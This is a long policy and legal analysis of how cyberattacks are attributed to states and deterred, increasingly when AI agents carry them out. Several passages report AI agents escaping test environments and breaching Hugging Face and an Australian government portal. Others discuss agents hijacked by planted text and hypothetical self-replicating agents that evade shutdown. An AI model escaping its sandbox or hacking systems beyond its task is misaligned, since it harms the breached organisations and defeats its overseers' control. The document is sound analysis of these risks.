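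In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, which a state meets if it supports an armed group and helps with the general planning of its activities. Some scholars want to apply this test to hackers, because states can deliberately keep their involvement just short of effective control. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say the law has changed. They also point out that the test was made for organised armed groups, and many hacking groups are too loosely organised to qualify.

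Attacks by criminals usually can't be attributed to a state under Article 8. It isn't enough that the state gave them money or tools, or left them alone.

An attack by a contractor may or may not count as the state's. QTFY's relay network, for example, served both Chinese government personnel and private customers. An attack would count as China's if a ministry told the company to break into a named target, but probably not if the company chose the target itself and sold the results to the ministry afterwards. An investigator who has traced an attack to the company needs an order, a contract or messages between the company and the ministry to tell these cases apart.

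### What governments have agreed about evidence

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that tracing an attack to a state's territory or computers may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". A group from 25 governments repeated both points in 2021 and advised states to consider the wider context of an incident before blaming anyone. Neither group said how much evidence is enough, and Britain and the United States say a state has no legal duty to publish any.

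Chen and colleagues could not agree on this either. The two Chinese authors think that the accusing state should generally have to produce evidence even when no court is involved. The two European authors accept that it should substantiate its claim, but would apply a formal burden of proof only before a court or tribunal.

The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, is influential but not binding. As Malik and colleagues quote it, the fact that an operation came from government computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the government was responsible. Somebody else may have broken into them.

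### Stopping attacks from a state's own territory

A state may have had a duty to stop an attack it did not carry out. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights.

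The *Tallinn Manual* says this duty, called due diligence, applies to cyberattacks that have serious consequences for another state. A state that knows or should know about such an attack must take all feasible steps to end it. Most of the Manual's experts rejected any general duty to prevent attacks or to monitor networks for them. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept due diligence as law, while the United States, Britain and Israel have said they don't see enough state practice to support it. The UN reports include it only as a voluntary norm.

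Suppose an agent attacks a hospital from three sandboxes in Germany, Brazil and Singapore, each of which exists for ten minutes. The hospital notices the next day, and its government notifies the other three governments. None of them knew about the attack while it was happening, and it is now too late to stop it. They can only help investigate, for instance by having the sandbox companies preserve their records.

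The duty might have more effect if the attacks continued. After twenty notifications about the same sandbox company, Germany could hardly claim ignorance. Notifications about longer-lived machines, such as control servers, are also more likely to arrive in time. The state where the operator lives has the strongest duty if it knows who the operator is. But a state that ignores its duty is responsible only for its own failure to act, so even a proven breach doesn't show that it sponsored the attack.

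### When the agent chooses its own targets

The articles concern people and organisations, and an agent is neither. In Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Samuli Haataja treats autonomous software as a tool. He contrasts Stuxnet, whose behaviour its makers had fixed in advance, with Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest for programs that attack and defend computers without human help. Mayhem often made choices that surprised its developers, but they had set its goal. Haataja concludes that people still control autonomous software, but in a different way.

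The argument fits Mayhem better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents left the environment they were supposed to work in. But Article 4 doesn't depend on that argument. An intelligence service that runs an agent is an organ of the state, so its decision to run the agent is an act of the state, whichever targets the agent picks. Nayak, Malik and colleagues make the same point in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), and note that the effective control test applies only if the state works through someone outside government.

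The law is much less clear in that case. Suppose a ministry asks a contractor for "anything useful" on a neighbour's energy industry, and the contractor's agent decides to break into a particular power company. The instruction was vague but plainly covered the attack. If the agent goes on to break into a hospital because the hospital shares a supplier with the power company, the ministry can say it neither ordered nor controlled that operation. Under Article 8, a state generally doesn't answer for a contractor who goes beyond its instructions. A state can therefore use contractors' agents to avoid some responsibility for the harm, provided it keeps its orders general.

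An agent can also leave better evidence of control than a rebel force does. If officials could watch the contractor's agent work and stop it at any time, they had the power over the operation that effective control requires. The agent's prompt and logs may record the state's instructions, if investigators can obtain them.

| Who runs the agent | What it does | Is the conduct the state's? |
|---|---|---|
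| An intelligence service | Attacks the target it was given | Yes (Article 4) |
| An intelligence service | Attacks something nobody chose | Yes (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A contractor | Attacks the target the state named | Yes (Article 8) |
| A contractor | Goes beyond the state's instructions | Probably not, unless the state controlled the operation |
| Criminals whom the state tolerates | Attacks a foreign company | No, though the state may have failed to stop it |
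| A private company | Escapes from a test | No |
| An intelligence service, until a stranger hijacks the agent | Follows the stranger's planted text | Probably not, but the state would have to show what happened |

Haataja warns in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that software which counter-attacks automatically would have to make complex legal and factual judgements, and that its mistakes could escalate a conflict. A defensive agent that disabled the last machine an attack passed through would often hit a hijacked router in an uninvolved country, and the defending state would be responsible for that under Article 4. An honest mistake about who attacked it would not fully excuse the state, because states take countermeasures at their own risk.

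### When nobody intended the attack

A state can be responsible for something it didn't mean to do. Haataja explains that intention matters only when the obligation in question requires it, and that a state can breach another's sovereignty, for example, without meaning to.

Accidents can still raise a question of causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). A state could argue that its agent's actions were unforeseeable. That argument would be weak if the state had switched off the model's safeguards, and weaker still if its agents had escaped before.

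Government bodies already run experiments of this kind. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a test in which AISI, apparently Britain's AI Security Institute, gave an agent internet access with the model provider's cyber safeguards switched off to measure what it could do. GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent's activity broke its terms of use. AISI reports that no agent escaped its sandbox. If AISI is the British institute, the agent's activity counts as Britain's under Article 4. But breaking a website's terms doesn't breach an obligation to another state, so Britain has committed no international wrong on these facts.

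Criminal law treats accidents differently. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a prosecutor must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

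Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". This shows how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with a person also adds the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove.

Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and crashed many computers. Its creator, Robert Morris, had not meant to do that damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI, however, intended its agents to hack only inside a test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also discusses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's clause on reckless damage, but that clause still requires intentional unauthorised access.

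The case for liability gets stronger each time an agent breaks out. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an accident can say it didn't know its agents could behave this way. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, according to Cohen and colleagues. OpenAI's position is worse than that of a company surprised by a first escape, because its staff had already found agents in control of an internal server and resumed the tests two days later. Still, a company can know that its agents might break out without knowing that one has broken into a particular organisation.

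Civil law may offer an easier route. On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops companies that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even without that defence, OpenAI will surely dispute the complaint's allegation that it acted knowingly.

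*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the CFAA to people and companies that operate agents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law, which leaves unclear whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system is an offence.

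The victim of an accident can be a state. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data during training and testing, though they didn't reach individuals' medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Australia's government didn't learn of the breach for almost three months. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI would face legal consequences.

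Albanese aimed his threat at the company, which fits the law. OpenAI was not acting for the US government, and nothing suggests that the government knew about the intrusion in time to stop it. The same rules would apply to a Chinese company. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, but that general duty doesn't show that the state controlled a particular operation.

### The three-level framework

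Malik and colleagues set a separate test for each of their three levels of attribution:

- Technical attribution identifies the state whose system carried out the attack, using several independent pieces of forensic evidence.
- Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system, using a record of the authorisation.
- Command attribution asks whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

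| Case | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | No public authorisation record | No public authorisation record |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Impossible to resolve on public evidence |

NotPetya, a worm that spread out of Ukraine, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. In 2020 the US indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, citing reused code and shared infrastructure that connected the worm to their unit's earlier attacks.

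That case also shows a weakness in the framework. The indictment named officers and their unit, which is enough to attribute the attack to Russia under Article 4. The operational level remains unproven only because nobody has published the order. Foreign investigators would rarely obtain such an order, so a government that waited for one would attribute fewer attacks to states than existing law allows.

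The command level comes from a different branch of law, the rules on when a commander is guilty of war crimes that their forces commit. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that those rules fit agents badly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander must have information about actual offences, and that knowing about "any kind of risk, however low" isn't enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter on commanders, but an agent may do its damage before any warning reaches the commander.

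The framework therefore adds little to the law on attributing attacks to states, and the paper says that it doesn't try to advance standards of evidence. It works better as a checklist that stops investigators from treating matching code as proof of who gave the order. None of the three worked examples tests it on an AI agent. Stuxnet and NotPetya were worms, and public accounts of Volt Typhoon mostly describe people using tools already on the victims' machines.

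The paper adds a fourth, non-legal level, which would require a government to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous attack. It finds that at most one of the six countries it studied, the United States, has a body that could lawfully receive such a notice now.

Nayak and colleagues draft treaty text that would excuse a state if its system scored high enough for human control and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The score is a weighted average of how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and stop it in time. All eleven past operations in the paper fall below the threshold, so the excuse would not have applied to any of them. It would still weaken existing law, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority.

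### Joint accusations and sanctions

Governments rarely take cyberattacks to an international court. More often, several of them accuse a state together, usually by sharing intelligence and then publishing statements on the same day. Each government makes its own assessment, so the wording can differ. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. The EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and urged China to deal with it. NATO acknowledged its members' statements without making an accusation of its own.

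Sanctions don't require attribution to a state, because governments can impose them on people and companies. A 2015 executive order lets the US Treasury, after consulting the State and Justice Departments, freeze a target's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with the target, without first going to court. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware criminals. Governments could also sanction companies that knowingly rent machines to attackers' agents, even if they never identify who runs the agents.

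The EU has been able to impose sanctions for cyberattacks since 2019. A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a name, and all the member states have to agree. The EU then freezes the target's assets and bans them from travelling to the EU. Targets can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, so governments need evidence they are willing to show judges. Under EU law, sanctioning a person doesn't attribute the attack to a state, and each member state decides for itself whether to do so.

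The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, partly over the NotPetya attack more than three years earlier. A procedure this slow can work for one very damaging attack, but it could not keep up with agents that attack hundreds of organisations a week.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, published by the Carnegie Endowment ten days before Hugging Face announced its breach, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that the EU has plenty of rules but that they don't fit agents. EU certification assesses a product before it goes on sale, as though it will always behave the same way. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools and on what it reads, and the EU has no good way of monitoring agents once they are running. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which may include the most dangerous ones.

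Csernatoni and Pawlak agree that states remain legally responsible for the agents they deploy, but expect that responsibility to become harder to prove. They also regard Europe's dependence on American intelligence as a single point of vulnerability. When considering sanctions, a member state that can't check American evidence itself has to decide whether to trust it. If American companies also run the models that attackers use, Europe depends on those companies for the logs as well.

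Their remedies include logging what agents do, shared channels for reporting unusual behaviour and the power to suspend an agent. These would help most with accidents and hijackings, where the operator has no reason to hide the logs. They also want oversight of access to powerful models, cloud computing and payment services, as well as clear legal authority to cut attackers off. These measures could also affect hostile operators who rely on companies that European governments can reach.

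## Whether weak attribution undermines deterrence

A government that indicts or sanctions hackers usually hopes to discourage the next attack as well as punish the last one. In the simplest model of deterrence by punishment, an attacker holds back if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain.

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and the penalty is a loss of 40. The attacker holds back if the chance of punishment is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. A government that caught and punished one attacker in three would deter this one, so deterrence requires far less than Clark and Landau's "full certainty".

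Identifying the sponsor is only one step towards punishment. Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the sponsor, a 60 per cent chance of deciding to act if it does, and a 50 per cent chance of then finding a penalty that hurts. The chance of effective punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, which is too low to deter the sponsor. Even perfect identification would raise it only to 30 per cent.

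False alarms make deterrence harder still. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, point out that an attacker compares the risk of punishment after an attack with the risk if it does nothing. Suppose a state with a bad reputation has a 10 per cent chance of punishment even if it does nothing, because the victim may mistake a computer failure for its work. Restraint lowers its risk only to 10 per cent, not to zero, so the chance of punishment after a real attack has to exceed 35 per cent to deter it.

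### Large attacks and small ones

Hackers steal from companies every day, but very damaging attacks by one major power on another are rare. *Tipping the Scales* (Lindsay, 2015) offers an explanation. The victim of a small theft won't pay for a long investigation, and its government won't risk a crisis over it. After a severe attack, a government will spend far more to find the culprit and risk more to punish it. An ambitious attack also takes longer and needs deeper access, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake. Large attacks should therefore be easier to attribute than small ones, and the threat of punishment should protect the most valuable targets best.

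The pattern fits this theory but doesn't prove it. States may avoid severe attacks because the attacks are technically difficult or because states have little reason to launch them in peacetime. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, adds that nobody can count the attacks that a state considered and then dropped, so the successes of deterrence are mostly invisible. Stuxnet is also a difficult case for Lindsay because it was an ambitious attack, yet for more than a year Iran blamed its broken centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by its own people.

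Agents weaken part of Lindsay's explanation. A long operation that needs many skilled people gives investigators many chances to find a careless login or recruit an informant. If a few people can supervise the same operation, investigators get fewer of these chances. But agents don't change how much a government will spend after a severe attack, or how much risk it will accept.

### When the victim knows but says nothing

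*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas et al., 2017) uses game theory to show that deterrence can fail even when attribution is good. In its "blame game", one player chooses whether to attack and the other whether to blame the attacker. Blame hurts only some attackers, whom the paper calls vulnerable. Others may be immune because, for example, the victim has no suitable way to hit back.

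An attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is. A vulnerable attacker holds back from a victim that is otherwise unlikely to blame it if

k > G ÷ l,

where k is the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it effectively, G is the gain from attacking and l is the loss from blame. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, this is the same 25 per cent threshold as before.

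The victim has a threshold too. Suppose that blaming a vulnerable attacker is worth 20 to a government, that blaming one it can't hurt costs 30, and that staying silent costs 5. If the government isn't sure which kind of attacker it faces, blame pays when the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(30 − 5) ÷ (20 + 30) = 50%.

If public anger raises the loss from staying silent to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The government then has reason to accuse somebody on much weaker grounds, although its evidence is no better.

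Edwards and colleagues also support the model with cases outside computing. When Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear facility, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone accuse Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible but could not retaliate safely, and accusing Israel without retaliating would have made it look weak.

The paper goes further and claims that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution. That is true against attackers who have nothing to fear from blame. But by the paper's own formula, a vulnerable attacker holds back once k is high enough, so better attribution would help against some states. The game also has only one possible attacker and leaves out false flags, which are a large part of why attacks by agents are hard to attribute.

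### When better evidence backfires

Baliga and colleagues' model has several potential attackers. The victim's evidence points to each of them with some probability, and the victim gains by punishing the right one but loses by punishing the wrong one. If one state starts attacking more often, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less risk of punishment. North Korea's record, for example, made it a plausible culprit when Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean IP addresses.

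In this model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it, provided the victim identifies the attackers in the newly detected cases as reliably as in the others. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the victim is likely to blame the additional ones on the wrong state.

In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who was responsible. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Some of its evidence points to Israel with 76 per cent probability, and some points unmistakably to Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates on either kind of evidence, so Israel takes only 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes only half.

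Suppose Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now right only about 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity, which makes the evidence against Israel less reliable as well. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

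Something similar could happen if governments got much better at detecting attacks by agents but no better at tracing them. Detecting more attacks would help defence, but a government that couldn't tell which ones came from a particular rival might become less willing to punish that rival.

Conclusive evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the US discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing the code is certainly North Korean, but an attack without it now seems less likely to be North Korean than before, so the US becomes less willing to retaliate. With the paper's numbers, North Korea attacks at 25 per cent of its opportunities before the discovery and 33 per cent afterwards. A model provider's records could have the same effect if governments came to expect them in every genuine case, because an attacker who ran a private model would then look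 more innocent than before.

The results depend on the attackers knowing roughly what evidence the victim can collect, so a government can avoid some of these problems by keeping its methods secret. It can also commit to a policy in advance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it isn't. Their 2020 paper adds that the extra aggression should be directed at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, not the most active ones. The easiest to deter are states whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who have most to lose from a stronger response.

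### Thirty chances to make a mistake

A state that spies on others doesn't attack only once. If investigators have a 5 per cent chance of attributing each operation, and the chances are independent, the chance that they attribute at least one of 30 is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The attacker still gains more than it loses if the penalty covers only the operation that investigators solved. With a gain of 10 each, 30 operations are worth 300. If each operation has a 5% chance of being solved and the penalty for each solved operation is 40, the expected total penalty is 30 × 0.05 × 40, or 60.

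The result changes if investigators can show that the same attacker carried out all 30 operations. Identifying the attacker in one then identifies the attacker in the rest, and the victim can set a penalty for the whole campaign. At 40 per operation, the full penalty is 1,200, and the expected penalty is about 0.79 × 1,200, or roughly 940. In this example, linking six operations is enough to raise the chance of punishment above 25 per cent.

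Disposable machines and widely shared tools make such links harder to find, although a reused account or key can still provide them. Attackers can also divide a campaign among contractors who have nothing in common. However, an operator who hands more work to agents will probably run more operations, and might expose a home directory or reuse a login in any of them.

The independence assumption may overstate the defender's chance of attributing repeated operations. Suppose that investigators always catch the 5 per cent of operators who are careless and never catch the rest. The average chance of attributing a single operation is still 5 per cent, but the chance of attributing at least one of 30 operations by the same operator is also 5 per cent. The true chance over 30 operations is probably between this figure and the one implied by independence, because even careful operators sometimes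 make mistakes.

### What naming, indictments and sanctions achieved

The United States made deterrence an explicit aim of its cyber policy in 2015. In April, the Defense Department published a strategy that called for it, and President Obama authorised sanctions for cyberattacks at almost the same time (*In Search of Cyber Deterrence*, War on the Rocks, 2015).

The best evidence that such threats work concerns Chinese theft of trade secrets. In May 2014 American prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398, the army unit that Mandiant had exposed a year earlier. In September 2015, with sanctions apparently on the way, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply.

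FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, which fits the timing of the indictments better than that of the agreement. But China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, and FireEye thought this had contributed to the decline. Security firms can also count only the intrusions they detect, so hackers who became stealthier would have seemed to stop. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was breaking the agreement.

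Edwards and colleagues suggest that the decline may show that China is vulnerable to exposure, but elsewhere say that indicting individuals may have had little effect on them or their government. Both could be true if the exposure worried Beijing and the charges did not.

Other cases give less reason for optimism:

| Attack | Response | Later activity blamed on the same state |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures, 2014 | Sanctions in January 2015; charges against one hacker in 2018 | WannaCry worm, 2017; theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, 2025 |
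| Russia's interference in the 2016 US election | Public accusation in October 2016; sanctions and the expulsion of 35 diplomats in December | NotPetya, 2017; Winter Olympics attack, 2018; SolarWinds campaign, discovered in 2020 |
| China's Microsoft Exchange intrusions, 2021 | Joint accusation by several governments in July 2021 | Storm-0558's theft of American officials' emails, 2023 |

None of these cases shows what the states would have done without the responses. Russia might have attacked more often, but the responses didn't stop its attacks.

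Poor attribution doesn't explain most of these failures of deterrence. Blagden lists attacks on American banks, the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Sands casino company and Sony, all between 2012 and 2014. The US identified the culprits as Iran or North Korea, but it had failed to deter either country despite being far more powerful. Edwards and colleagues call the sanctions over Sony largely symbolic. American officials had no comparable North Korean company to attack in return, and a harsher response could have led to escalation.

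Attribution mattered more in the early 2000s, when hackers stole helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software in a campaign later known as Titan Rain. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the US didn't retaliate because it was unsure of the source.

Baliga and colleagues find that gaining a less destructive way to retaliate can sometimes undermine deterrence, while gaining a more destructive one always benefits the victim. A government with only harsh options may use one of them, but a government that can also impose sanctions may settle for those. Sanctions may still be the right choice, because the model leaves out the danger that a harsh response will start a war.

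The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence by punishment suits nuclear weapons, where success means that nobody uses them, but not cyberspace, where states are in constant contact and small operations never stop. They favour persistent engagement, in which a government continually finds and disrupts its opponents' operations. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018. The Washington Post reported that the command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda, on the day of that year's midterm elections.

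Persistent engagement needs less attribution than punishment does, because a government can disrupt a server without proving who sponsors it. But disposable machines are poor targets, since the attacker was about to abandon them anyway. To disrupt a swarm of agents, a government would have to find something that lasts, such as a shared message store or a model account. Blagden objects that attacking opponents before they strike may encourage them to strike first, because they could lose their capabilities by waiting.

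### What agents change

Agents mainly make attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack brings in 12 and costs 2 in skilled work, for a gain of 10. If agents cut that cost almost to nothing, the gain rises to about 12. With a penalty of 40, the chance of punishment needed to deter the attack then rises fairly little, from 25 to about 30 per cent.

Agents make a bigger difference to attacks that weren't worthwhile before. A theft that brings in 3 and costs 4 loses money for a human team but becomes profitable if an agent does the work for almost nothing. By Lindsay's reasoning, victims will hardly investigate thefts this small, so there could be many of them and very little punishment.

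Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could run campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months. It notes that Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine became less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the hackers used up what they had prepared. Agents could help a state sustain sophisticated attacks for longer. They could also give a medium-sized criminal gang skills that only elite units, such as the NSA's best hackers, have had.

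Attribution gets harder as more groups become able to launch an attack. Suppose that only four states could have launched an attack and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them, so each has a 25 per cent chance of being responsible. If agents enable 12 criminal gangs to launch such attacks, each as often as a state does, the chance that any given state was responsible falls to about 6 per cent. Investigators would then need much better evidence to be as certain as before.

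Each attacker becomes less suspect when new attackers appear, or when one attacker becomes much more active and the others can hide behind it. An increase in the number of attacks doesn't have this effect by itself. Baliga and colleagues point out that if every attacker doubles its activity, each becomes slightly more suspect, because false alarms make up a smaller share of the total.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of people controlling them. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly 90 each. A victim that saw 90 agents could be facing one criminal or a government department.

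States may also give agents to proxies to make their involvement easier to deny. Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn against this in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* because a proxy group may lack the discipline to keep the agents under control. A state that did so anyway would weaken the evidence against itself, but it would risk the group losing the agents or using them against someone else.

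False flags are the other way to deflect blame. Balassone and colleagues showed that rough imitation of a known group has become easy. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers are most likely to imitate states that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A government would otherwise find these states easiest to punish, so imitation weakens the threat of punishment where it was most credible. It also makes the imitated states' denials more plausible when they are guilty.

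### Nobody to punish

Punishment can't discourage an agent that has escaped its operator's control, because the agent has no territory, budget or reputation for a government to threaten. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that spreads copies of itself and divides its model among many machines, so that it can repair the network when defenders remove part of it. Seizing one computer would achieve little, and nobody could be sure of having found the last copy. They acknowledge that running a model this way would be slow and difficult, since its parts would have to exchange large amounts of data over unreliable connections.

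A government can still punish whoever built or released the agent. The threat would then discourage carelessness instead of hostility, and it would work best on companies and states that are easy to identify anyway. But choosing whom to punish may be difficult. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that moral responsibility is spread among users, tool-makers and third parties, partly because nobody can fully explain an agent's actions beforehand or afterwards. If each of them can plausibly blame the others, each has less reason to be careful.

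Edwards and colleagues describe a possible solution. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable because Hamas controlled the territory. This gave Hamas a reason to restrain Islamic Jihad. A government could similarly announce that it would hold a state accountable for attacks by agents that the state had supplied to others or refused to shut down. Such a threat would be less convincing if the agents were spread over rented machines in thirty countries, because no single government would control them. Punishing a state merely for failing to stop an attack could also be illegal.

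### Retaliating against the wrong state

Retaliating against the wrong party is more dangerous than failing to retaliate. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, the culprits in this case, known as Solar Sunrise, were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

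The investigators had time to discover their mistake, but if agents complete an attack in hours, a government may feel it has to respond just as quickly, when the early evidence consists mostly of addresses and tools that anyone could have used. Punishing an attack usually doesn't require the speed that blocking one does. A state that expects sanctions six months later can still decide the attack isn't worth it. Delay weakens the threat mostly when a government is likely to lose interest, or when the records that would identify the attacker expire in the meantime.

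Some governments may automate their response to attacks. Dubber and Lazar expect states to be tempted by a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate without human input if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership or cut it off from the internet. The name comes from plans to automate nuclear retaliation. They think such a system would appeal particularly to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons.

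To choose a target, a dead hand would have to attribute the attack automatically, with damaged networks and missing logs. Language models still make confident mistakes when they analyse attacks, and a planted sentence can change their answers. A dead hand that always attacked the same rival would not need attribution, but any third party could then start a war between the two. Dubber and Lazar give no example of a state that has built one.

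Even very damaging cyberattacks have seldom led to serious escalation. Just Security attributes this partly to human operators, who calibrated their operations carefully and could pause or abort them. The greatest danger it identifies with agents is an operation that spreads into, or appears to target, the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons. The victim might believe a nuclear strike was coming and have only minutes to find out who was responsible and what they wanted. Just Security proposes that states promise not to use agents against such systems and require senior officials to approve high-risk operations.

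Governments also have to decide how serious an attack must be before they retaliate. Blagden explains that a low or vague threshold discourages more attacks but makes unwanted escalation more likely, while a high, explicit one lets attackers know how much they can do without provoking retaliation. Agents make this choice harder because an attacker can use them to carry out thousands of operations that each stay just below the threshold.

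### Punishing interests instead of names

Blagden thinks the attribution problem is exaggerated because an attacker who wants to coerce somebody has to reveal what it wants. If hackers disable a port to force a government to abandon a territorial claim, the victim can see who benefits without tracing any machines. Several states may share the goal, but the victim can threaten the goal itself. For example, if a NATO member attacked Russia anonymously, Russia wouldn't need to know which member it was, because it could retaliate against interests the whole alliance shares.

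By this argument, states that run long campaigns can't rely completely on disposable machines to hide them. An agent can change its address, but a state reveals its aims when it uses the results to pursue them. Blagden makes the same point about spying, which has to stay secret until somebody uses the information. China, for example, is believed to have used stolen F-35 data in its own aircraft, and the similar design pointed to the theft.

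But Blagden's argument leaves out many attacks. About 60 per cent of the incidents in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a record of publicly known incidents between rival states, are espionage. A spy agency can often use what it learns without anyone noticing, or years after the theft. Blagden also excludes people who hack for fun or money, who are among those who gain most from cheap agents. And when an agent chooses its own victims, the choice may not reveal its operator's interests.

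Retaliating against shared interests would also hurt states that had nothing to do with the attack, and Blagden accepts that this has moral and political drawbacks. International law allows countermeasures only against the state responsible. A government that punished a whole alliance for one member's attack would probably turn the innocent members against it, so attackers may not believe the threat.

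Blagden's idea is more useful for testing whether somebody has framed a state, or whether an attack was an accident. A state that didn't intend an attack can give up its benefits. If somebody disabled a rival's radar in China's name, Beijing could consult the victim and refuse to exploit the gap. A guilty state would lose something by doing this, so it would be better evidence than a denial. The test works less well for stolen data, because a state can return the files and keep a copy.

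### Making attacks fail

Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes four ways to discourage attacks, and punishment is only one of them. The four differ in how much attribution they require.

| Method | Why an attacker holds back | Attribution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | It expects retaliation | The sponsor, or the operator for criminal charges |
| Denial | It expects the attack to fail or cost too much | None |
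| Entanglement | The damage would hurt the attacker too | None |
| Norms | It would lose standing with other states | The sponsor, with evidence that others believe |

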